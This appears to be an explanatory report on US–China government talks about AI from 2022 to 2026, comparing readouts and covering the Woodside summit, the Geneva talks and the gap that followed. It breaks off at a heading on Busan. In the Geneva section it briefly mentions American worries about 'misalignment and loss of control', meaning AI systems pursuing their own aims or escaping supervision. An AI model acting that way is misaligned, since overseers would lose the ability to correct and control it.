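# US–China talks on artificial intelligence, and the case for cooperating on it

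## Background: how relations broke down in 2022 and 2023

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 their governments have held talks on its dangers, with long interruptions, first under Joe Biden and Xi Jinping and then under Donald Trump and Xi. The talks have covered who decides on the use of nuclear weapons, how to test powerful AI systems before release, and how one government should warn the other when such a system does serious harm. They have produced little in writing so far.

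The AI talks began at a bad time for relations. In August 2022, China closed eight older channels to the United States in a single day over a dispute about Taiwan. American restrictions on selling advanced chips followed in October, and the Chinese balloon incident in February 2023. The two sides took fifteen months to agree to reopen most of the closed channels, so their fate is a fair guide to how much strain a new channel on AI could withstand.

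### Some terms

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 talks include only outside experts, such as scientists, scholars and retired generals. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outsiders. Outsiders can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot make promises on a government's behalf.

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. Washington and Beijing write theirs separately, and the differences can be large. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two readouts of a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and found the Americans "advertising deals" and the Chinese "advertising a doctrine". Sometimes only the wording differs. After the next summit, in Washington that September, the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States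 reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's new name for AI. Sometimes a claimed agreement is in neither text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

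Much of the official interest is in frontier models, which are AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notice or a hotline, that lowers the chance of misreading a rival without limiting weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the Open Skies Treaty as an example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The treaty's members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The country being observed may inspect the aircraft before it takes off, and members agree beforehand on which sensors it carries. These rules make foreign surveillance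 flights less alarming without requiring any member to give up weapons.

### August 2022: eight channels closed

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan at the start of August 2022. Taiwan governs itself; China claims it and objects to its having official contacts of its own. On 4 August the Chinese military began exercises in six zones just off the island's coasts, and Chinese officials told state media that missiles had flown over it, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022). The diplomatic response came a day later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) is a list of eight items, three of them cancellations:

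- talks between theatre commanders, the officers who lead each side's forces in the region;
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of defence officials;
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which officers discuss how their ships and aircraft can operate near each other safely.

The other five are suspensions:

- cooperation on the repatriation of illegal immigrants;
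- legal assistance in criminal matters;
- cooperation against transnational crime;
- counternarcotics cooperation;
- talks on climate change.

The military items have some connection with Taiwan, where those forces would meet, but the other five have none. Making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another is known as linkage, and this was a blunt form of it. China withdrew from work on drugs and the climate, where it had interests of its own, to punish the United States over Taiwan. AI was not on the list because there was nothing on AI to suspend. Bucknall and colleagues note that it first became a topic for a Biden–Xi meeting only in 2023.

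The ministry's list of suspensions did not include contact between the presidents, who met in Bali, Indonesia, that November, or between the defence ministers. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had met his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Singapore in June and met him again in Cambodia in November, CNN (2023) reported. Both times, Austin argued for keeping lines of communication open between the two militaries. For six months after the suspensions, the ministers were still meeting, while the officers and officials below them had lost their regular meetings.

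### Chips, then a balloon

In October 2022 the Biden administration issued its first broad export controls on advanced chips, which forbid selling certain technology to China or require a licence to do so. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the controls are explicitly meant to protect an American lead in AI by denying China the most advanced chips, on which advanced AI depends. The two governments thus became rivals over AI a year before they agreed to discuss its risks, and all their talks since have taken place with the controls in force.

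Relations nevertheless improved a little that autumn. According to Pacific Forum, a research institute that follows Asian diplomacy, the effort to build "guardrails", meaning habits and contacts that stop competition from turning into conflict, began with the Bali meeting. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to continue the work in Beijing in early February 2023.

Then a large Chinese balloon appeared over the continental United States. On Friday 3 February, the day he was due to leave, Blinken telephoned China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, to postpone the visit. He told reporters that the balloon had "created the conditions that undermine the purpose of the trip". China expressed regret the same day and said the craft was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. On Saturday an American F-22 fighter shot it down off the coast of South Carolina.

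On 4 February, the day of the shootdown, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, according to a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post. China declined. Its defence ministry said on 9 February that it had done so because the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue and exchanges between the two militaries" (The Washington Times, 2023).

The two governments also disagreed about what the balloon was. A senior State Department official said that American U-2 aircraft had flown past it and found it capable of collecting signals intelligence, and that it belonged to a fleet that had crossed more than forty countries. China maintained that it was a civilian airship. Calls between defence ministers are meant for such disagreements. Austin asked for one only after the missile had hit, so it could not have prevented the shootdown, but it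 could have let each side say what it would do next.

The refusal seems to reflect a disagreement about what a channel is for. The Pentagon saw it as safety equipment for use in a crisis, while the Chinese explanation was that talks required a decent atmosphere, which the Americans had spoiled. If talks depend on the atmosphere, a hotline is most likely to go unanswered when it is needed. Washington was not wholly consistent either, since Blinken had just postponed a visit on rather similar grounds. But he was able to make that visit in June, and postponing it was less serious than refusing a call within hours of a missile launch.

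The Washington Times expected the episode to strengthen critics of the Pentagon's long effort to build trust with the Chinese military. These critics argue that the effort misjudges an army whose first loyalty is to the ruling Communist Party. If they are right, more meetings between officers will not help much, because party leaders decide whether the military answers the phone.

### What came back, and when

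Climate talks were the first to resume. The two countries' climate envoys were already talking again when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, and the presidents welcomed this, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The presidents also announced the return of counternarcotics cooperation, with a new working group, and of all three military channels from the August list, including telephone calls between theatre commanders. China had "cancelled" the military talks and only "suspended" the rest, but the distinction appears to have meant little, since the military channels returned at the same time as counternarcotics cooperation and before some of the other suspended talks.

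That made five of the eight. The White House did not mention the repatriation of migrants, legal assistance, or crime other than the drug trade. Repatriation has since resumed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that cooperation on narcotics, telephone and online fraud, and the return of illegal immigrants had yielded results. According to the Chinese government's account of the September 2026 summit, the two countries' police have worked on several joint cases over new synthetic drugs and their chemical ingredients, and have made dozens of arrests.

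The maritime working group met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, four and a half months after the leaders' announcement at Woodside. CNN (2024) counted eighteen officials on each side. The group had last met in December 2021, by video link, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), the American military headquarters for the region. In Honolulu, officers reviewed the safety incidents that had accumulated and the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The head of the American delegation called the group the command's "primary means to directly discuss air and maritime operational safety" with the Chinese military, so the command had been without its main channel for these discussions for more than two years.

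The talks have continued since, under two American presidents. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, the underlying agreement dates from 1998 and the two sides have met twice a year since 2024. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, the same week as the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. A separate group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

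The problem of the unanswered call is less settled. At the September 2026 summit, more than three and a half years after Austin's request, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* called the Chinese statement "light on details", and the statement does not indicate whether the memorandum would require either side to answer.

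The August list covered only official cooperation, and much unofficial work continued. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. In that field, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and has stayed ahead, according to Bucknall and colleagues. However, most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author, and their chart omits 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it shows little about how the events of 2023 affected joint research.

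### Official steps on AI, 2023 to 2026

AI joined this repaired set of channels as a newcomer, and under Trump it entered through the trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed in New York to set up a dialogue, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. China's commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described a first exchange on the subject within its economic consultations with Washington. The presidents then took it up themselves. They met three times in 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected a fourth meeting in December. The main official steps on AI are these:

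| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, at Woodside, affirm the need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI | White House |
| May 2024 | Officials hold a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva | Bucknall and colleagues |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Bucknall and colleagues |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng agree in New York to set up an AI dialogue; the US proposes a system of notifications | The Business Times |
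| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington, establish the AI Dialogue and agree to create a channel for AI incidents | Xinhua, The Korea Times |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent announces plans to exchange testing practices for advanced models | The Straits Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen, calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for human control; Bessent later reports an unwritten understanding on military decisions | Xinhua, VOA |
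| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami | The Straits Times |

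## Why AI stayed on the agenda in 2023

AI came onto the agenda late. On 9 November 2023, six days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, American officials briefed reporters on the summit. In their opening remarks they listed Ukraine, the Israel–Hamas conflict, the South China Sea, human rights, the climate and drugs, but not AI (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials*, 2023). When a reporter asked whether fentanyl, AI and American detainees would come up, one official said it was "possible". On 14 November, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) reported that the presidents would probably agree on a formal channel for AI, and they did so the next day.

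The officials may have been holding back a result. They were nearly as guarded about military contacts, which the presidents also restored at Woodside. Still, nobody in Washington presented the summit as a meeting about AI.

### Alarm after ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023, talk about AI had reached "a fever pitch", according to Fortune (2023).

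Some people in both countries warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by scientists, company heads and officials. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee in 2023 of concerns that a powerful enough AI without safeguards could threaten humanity. That year Zhang Ya-Qin, director of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that people might have been better off never discovering uranium. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway improvement in AI, would end in catastrophe by default.

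Wasil and Durgin collected statements of this kind but did not try to measure how common they were. Their collection shows that leaders in both capitals could hear such warnings from respected figures, but not that Biden or Xi believed them. Biden did say at his press conference after the summit that wherever he travelled "every major leader wants to talk about the impact of artificial intelligence" (White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023)).

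The alarm about AI explains the timing fairly well. It does less to explain why the two governments discussed AI with each other, since both could discuss it elsewhere, and did so at a British summit on AI safety in early November.

### Kissinger's visit and the path to the summit

Henry Kissinger, whose secret trip to Beijing in 1971 led to President Nixon's visit, pressed for direct talks between the United States and China. In May, Bove (2023) reported Kissinger's view that relations between the two powers resembled those in Europe before the First World War, except that today's rivals have nuclear weapons and may be close to creating, in AI, a second tool that could wipe out mankind.

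In July, Henry Kissinger, who no longer held office, went to Beijing. He discussed Taiwan, Ukraine and AI with Wang Yi on the 19th, according to Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023), and met Xi the next day. Two serving officials, climate envoy John Kerry and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, also visited Beijing that month, but neither met Xi, the South China Morning Post noted.

The evidence that Kissinger raised AI with Xi is weaker than the evidence that he raised it with Wang. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, write that his discussions with Xi stressed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), covers the history of US–China relations and the importance of Taiwan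 to China but does not mention AI. Chinese readouts are selective, so the omission is only weak evidence that the two did not discuss it.

Kissinger continued to press the idea in the autumn. In his New York office on 11 October, he met Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations at Peking University. By Wang's account, published by the university, Kissinger proposed that the two governments and private institutions hold talks and do joint research on AI to prevent risks, and he offered to coordinate the American side of the private talks.

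Two days later *Foreign Affairs* published his essay with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Their argument rests on the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadly rivals, yet both stood to lose if nuclear weapons spread or someone launched one by accident, so they found limited things to agree on. Kissinger and Allison did not think the method would carry over unchanged, and gave three reasons:

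- Private companies, rather than governments, are driving AI forward.
- Nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, while AI is digital and hard to observe.
- AI is advancing too fast for negotiations that last decades.

They nonetheless saw a "narrow window of opportunity", because only the United States and China could then train the most sophisticated models. They asked Biden and Xi to talk privately at the coming Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each president would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A joint advisory group of scientists would then prepare the next round.

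The presidents discussed AI that November and agreed on government talks. Neither government's readout mentions a scientists' group. Wang Jisi gave Kissinger and Allison part of the credit, but he was writing a tribute just after Kissinger's death and may have overstated their role. American officials had also raised the subject before the essay appeared. On 29 August, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told China's premier, Li Qiang, that the United States wanted to work with China on climate change, AI and fentanyl (Shepardson, 2023, *Commerce secretary says US wants to work with China*).

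The two governments recorded Raimondo's meeting differently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI first among the areas in which she had offered cooperation. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting* gave climate change and fentanyl as examples of shared challenges. In August, the Chinese government seemed keener than the American one to put AI in the written record. *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (McDonald, 2023) reported that on the same trip she also turned down a Chinese appeal to loosen export controls.

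Her trip was one of many. On 9 November, the officials said that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had met Wang Yi three times in eight months, and that the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce had all gone to Beijing. China's vice president, foreign minister and a vice premier had visited the United States. Smaller groups of officials had begun consultations on arms control, maritime issues and debt. The summit followed most of a year of work to repair relations, very little of which was about AI.

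### Two readouts of Woodside

In their opening remarks at Woodside, Biden named drugs, AI and climate change as problems the two countries had to tackle together, while Xi moved quickly to the economy and protectionism, according to the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year*.

The White House readout had one sentence on AI, about the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. Speaking more informally to the press, Biden promised to "get our experts together" on risk and safety.

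China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account of the conversation, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). It mentions AI more often than the American account does, but never with the word "risk" or "safety". In it, Xi names AI, along with climate change, as an emerging area of common interest and lists it among fields for cooperation, and Biden offers to strengthen cooperation on it. According to this account, the two sides agreed to promote "China-U.S. government talks on AI", with no stated purpose.

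After the summit, Wang Yi answered questions from reporters, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published his answers as *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023). He placed the AI talks under "global governance", next to climate, rather than under military and security matters. He said American restrictions on Chinese trade and technology were creating "risks", but did not use the word for AI.

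The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" in a commentary and found the Chinese version vaguer than the American one. The vagueness was useful because an official holding the White House text could insist that the talks were about dangerous AI systems, while a Chinese official could raise anything connected with AI, including the chips that the United States refused to sell. Xi had complained about export controls at the summit. Newsday reported that at the talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

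In both texts, the governments were specific about the military channels and the working group on drugs, but they gave no date, lead agency or list of subjects for AI.

### What each side stood to gain

AI was appealing partly because it was a new topic. To restore the military talks, Beijing had to end its punishment over Taiwan, and it saved face by setting a condition, that they resume "on the basis of equality and respect". AI talks needed no such face-saving, because China had never withdrawn from them. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) identified AI as the only new item among Biden's three announcements.

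The novelty of AI can only partly explain why it stayed on the agenda, since China had turned the subject down before. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told Semafor he had heard that the United States had approached China several times about talks on military AI and, in the view of American diplomats, "had gotten burned" because the Chinese were not engaging seriously. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that something else had changed by 2023. One difference is that Washington was now offering talks on AI in general.

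The AI agreement also required little from either government. According to Brookings, another American think tank, China's cooperation on drugs won it something it had long wanted, the lifting of US sanctions on its Institute of Forensic Science, which Washington had blacklisted over abuses in Xinjiang. Neither readout records any such trade for AI. The United States had updated its chip controls within the past year, and the officials who briefed reporters on 9 November cited this as a strength. The agreement also carried little political risk in the United States, though the day after the summit The Washington Times (2023) reported critics' warnings that Washington could not trust a communist government on AI rules.

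#### Chinese wishes

Beijing probably valued the prestige that came with the talks. Wang Yi pointed out to reporters that Biden had invited Xi to a standalone meeting and that the Americans were calling it a summit. Xi spoke of the two countries' shared responsibilities as major powers. Government talks on AI with the leading AI power were consistent with this image of China as a major power, though no Chinese official gave prestige as a reason for them.

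There is firmer evidence that China wanted a say in the rules for AI. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative. In passages that Wasil and Durgin quote, it supported discussion of an international AI institution within the United Nations and supported testing AI systems according to their risk. It also said every country should be able to take part in governing AI and share in its benefits.

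The third wish concerned chips. Before the summit, Semafor cited the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who expected Beijing to use an AI working group "to complain about tech controls". In a later article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote that China had long sought a dialogue on AI safety as a way to get more of the technology it needs to catch up. He cites the Geneva talks, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

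McGuire was close to the events, but he is describing Chinese motives from the American side, and his article argues for tighter controls. China could also object to the controls and still worry about AI. Before the summit, a Chinese embassy spokesman told Semafor that China wanted to cope with the risks of military AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University, translated in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, saw some common ground on defence but expected more from subjects such as AI's effects on society and its use against crime and terrorism. Still, the chip motive is the best supported of the three because it matches what Xi said at Woodside and what his diplomats did in Geneva.

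#### American wishes

The Biden administration said openly that it mainly wanted stability. On 9 November an official described the goals as managing competition, lowering the risk of conflict and keeping channels open. Another said the balloon episode had shown how hard it was to reach Beijing in a crisis. Neither official was talking about AI, but a new channel on almost any subject would have served this purpose, and Beijing would agree to one on AI.

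Washington was worried about military AI before 2023. When Biden restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council had what The Japan Times (2023) called "a second agenda: arms control". They thought a Chinese military short of chips would build AI weapons more slowly, giving governments time to work out rules. On this reading, the chip controls and the talks were parts of the same policy. The Chinese, who faced the controls before the talks, understandably took a different view.

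Within military AI, Americans cared most about nuclear weapons. The South China Morning Post reported just before the summit that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous drones. Sheehan told Semafor that American experts had pushed for years for a promise that only humans would direct nuclear weapons. Mark MacCarthy of Brookings doubted that either country would give up AI in drones, which both already used, and thought a nuclear agreement was more likely. The presidents made neither pledge at Woodside. Their agreement of November 2024 covered nuclear weapons but not drones, in line with MacCarthy's guess.

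There is less public evidence that Washington sought the talks to learn about Chinese plans. Officials spoke of clearing up misperceptions and avoiding surprises, and one wondered whether China wanted better relations or only a short-term pause. These remarks were about the relationship as a whole, and no official tied them to AI.

### AI beside the other channels

AI was one of many subjects the two governments could discuss in 2023. After Woodside, the White House named ten areas of continuing consultation besides AI, from arms control to agriculture and disability, and Wang Yi claimed more than 20 results. AI stood out because Biden made it one of three headline announcements, after drugs and military contacts.

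Two of the most used channels between the US and China were nearly as new as the AI talks. Yellen and her Chinese counterparts set up an economic working group and a financial working group in 2023, after her first visit to China as treasury secretary (BNN Bloomberg's *US-China Economy Talks Resume as Yellen Urges Maintaining Links* (2024)). Each group met for the seventh time in December 2024, the economic group in Johannesburg (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2024)) and the financial group in Nanjing (CGTN's *China-US financial working group holds 7th meeting* (2024)).

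The counternarcotics group first met in Beijing in January 2024 (White House, *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting*, 2024). Senior officials met again in Washington that July (White House, *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Senior Official Meeting*, 2024). The fullest American account of the results is the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), a November briefing before the presidents' last meeting, in Lima.

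| Channel | Meetings to the end of 2024 | Results that officials reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and financial working groups | Seven each | Regular exchanges on economic policy and on American concerns | U.S. Treasury, CGTN, BNN Bloomberg |
| Military contacts | At least four at working level, besides calls and meetings between senior officers | For the first time, each side gave notice of a long-range missile launch | White House, CNN |
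| Counternarcotics | At least two | China put controls on more than 55 drugs and precursor chemicals, closed dozens of online sellers and arrested hundreds of people | White House, White House, White House |
| Climate | Continuing contact between envoys | Three joint statements in four years | White House |
| AI | One, in Geneva | Talks that officials called "difficult but productive"; support for each other's UN resolutions on AI | White House, Bucknall and colleagues |

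The administration was reviewing its own record a few days after losing an election, so the results column is probably a little too positive. The drug talks, for instance, started slowly. In April 2024 The Wire China's *The Fentanyl Fix* (2024) found that progress was "proving hard to come by", but by November there had been arrests and new controls.

The main result claimed for the AI talks is harder to accept. In the November briefing, an official said that they had "paved the way" for China to co-sponsor an American resolution on AI at the United Nations in March 2024, and for the United States to co-sponsor a Chinese one that summer. The only official AI meeting took place in Geneva in May, so it cannot have produced the March result, though diplomats may well have talked while preparing for it. The summer resolution did come after the meeting. The presidents agreed the sentence on nuclear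 weapons, the most substantial agreement on AI in this period, in Lima a few days after the briefing.

Biden and Xi kept discussing AI, but their officials rarely met on it. The two leaders talked about it again by telephone in April 2024, along with drugs, military contacts and the climate (NY1, 2024), and the White House listed it among the topics they reviewed in Lima. Between those two conversations, their officials met on AI once, while the economic and financial groups met every few months.

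AI may have been left to wait partly because neither government had given anything up or promised anything specific on it, so neither lost much by the delay. On drugs, the United States had made a concession and wanted something in return, and the police on both sides had suspects to pursue. The administration's priorities also suggest that AI could wait. In the November briefing, an official recalled that Woodside had focused on three issues: the military, drugs and AI. Asked what Biden still wanted from Xi, the same official spoke of keeping the channels working, "law enforcement and mil-mil in particular".

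## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the gap that followed

The two governments took six months to start the talks they had promised at Woodside, longer than they took to follow up on drugs or military contacts. On 13 May 2024 the White House (2024) announced that an American delegation would hold talks in Geneva the next day.

American officials told reporters to expect little. One said the talks would concentrate on "risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems" and would not aim for a particular result, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Breaking Defense described the delegation's leaders as "mid-tier officials". In private, the Americans seem to have hoped for more. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American team arrived with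 high hopes but soon lost them, because the Chinese treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic question and turned the conversation to export controls.

### Who sat on each side

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Department of Commerce also sent officials.

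Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists five other Chinese bodies: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office.

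McGuire complains that the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a similar complaint in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, calling the meeting "a mismatch" and blaming the mismatch for the drift into politics and trade.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 dialogue, finds that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" on both sides in Geneva because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the meeting. The two governments' lists of participants only partly support this. China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates algorithms, and its industry ministry, which deals with technical standards, both sent people. Apart from the delegation leaders, the lists name institutions rather than people, so they don't show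 how many of those present knew how to test an AI model.

They do show a difference between the leaders. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, whereas Yang worked on the United States.

### Two readouts, two complaints

Each government published its own account of the talks. The White House (2024) published the American one, and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) contains the official English version of the Chinese one.

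| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI, global governance, and AI's part in economic and social development |
| Own position | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to benefit from it | The United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI |
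| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
| What next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The Chinese text goes slightly further than China's account of the Woodside summit by stating that both sides recognised AI's risks as well as its opportunities.

Neither government recorded a reply to the other's complaint. The Americans did not explain what misuse they meant. They may have partly meant the planting of malware in American power, water and transport networks, which an article on the website China-US Focus that June predicted they would keep accusing China of. The Chinese complaint was probably about the American chip controls, which had been in force for a year and a half.

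MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither readout mentions weapons or lists a defence ministry among the participants. The Americans did care about military uses, though. Earlier in May, a State Department official had urged China to match an American commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (RSIS, 2024) by Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore.

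### How the choice of lead ministry sets the agenda

The ministry that leads a delegation chairs its side, usually speaks for it, and may also write the public record. Yang's department released the Chinese readout on its social media account. More importantly, the lead ministry brings its ordinary business to the talks. Yang's department deals with the whole relationship with the United States, in which chip controls were one of China's main grievances, so a protest about them was an obvious item for its opening statement.

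Testing advanced models was outside the department's competence. According to the Asia Society, the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the regulators and planners who manage AI in China. So although Yang could protest with full authority, he could promise almost nothing about how Chinese companies would test their systems.

The American choice of delegates probably had the same effect. The delegation included the Department of Commerce, which runs the chip controls, so the Chinese were meeting with the agency they most wanted to complain to.

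A year later China held similar talks with Britain under a different lead. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, co-chaired them in Beijing, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The four Chinese government agencies that had supported Yang in Geneva also supported Sun. So Beijing could have chosen an office closer to the subject to lead its talks with the Americans. The comparison is imperfect because the chip rules were American, which gave China less to protest about with Britain.

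Beijing's choice of lead may also have reflected its aims for the talks. If it mainly wanted a place to object to the controls, as McGuire believes, it would naturally pick the department best placed to do so.

Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times a different explanation. He said the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that companies would soon build AI able to match people at any intellectual task, so American worries about "misalignment and loss of control", meaning systems that pursue aims of their own or escape supervision, struck them as "a bit abstract". He also thought they tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that the lack of interest was genuine, since Chinese technologists follow American work closely.

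On any of these accounts, the conversation would probably have been better if China had sent engineers, but it is much less clear that this would have made the Chinese government want an agreement.

### A second round "at an appropriate time"

The Chinese readout called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implies a second. Geopolitechs inferred the same from both governments' texts and thought another round likely.

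Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed AI outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and their governments recorded the result differently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". On AI, the White House readout (2024) mentions only a discussion of "progress and next steps" on safety and risk. Sullivan told the press afterwards about "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, 2024).

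This time the Chinese text was more definite than the American one, the reverse of what happened at Woodside, though it gave no date beyond "an appropriate time". The same sentence covered a call between the two sides' theatre commanders, and Sullivan could already tell reporters which two officers would take part. When a Chinese reporter asked him what the administration hoped to achieve before it left office in January, he named drugs and military communication, then Taiwan, the South China Sea and China's support for Russia's defence industry, but did not mention AI.

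The Biden administration did not hold another round in the eight months it had left after Geneva, so that part of the gap cannot be attributed to Trump. The US Treasury was responsible for the economic and financial working groups, which kept meeting, and it had a regular counterpart in China. On the US side, the AI talks were led by a director on the president's staff and an acting envoy, and the new president could be expected to replace both.

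#### The change of administration

In his last days in office, Sullivan argued that Trump, like Biden, should work with Xi on a global framework for AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to take up the talks, but that its view was "far more laissez-faire" and it "didn't seem particularly interested".

The new administration's policy supports his view. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Washington now saw AI as a race between American and Chinese chips and models, which it would win if the world ran American models on American hardware. Talks on shared risks did little to help it win. Trump's officials also had no stake in a channel that Biden's had opened, and the two countries spent much of 2025 in a trade war. Harjani had warned a week after the Geneva talks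 that a Trump administration might suspend them.

No official US–China round on AI is known to have taken place in 2025. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says the "originally scheduled" second round did not begin as planned after Trump returned to office. "Scheduled" seems too strong for a meeting that was to happen at an appropriate time. Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, also says there was no formal dialogue in the two years after Geneva. The gap lasted until the presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

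Neither government appears to have announced an end to the dialogue, whereas in August 2022 China published a list of what it was cancelling. China's meeting with Britain in May 2025 suggests that it was still willing to discuss AI with a Western government, so the lack of interest that year probably came more from the United States.

### Busan, October 2025

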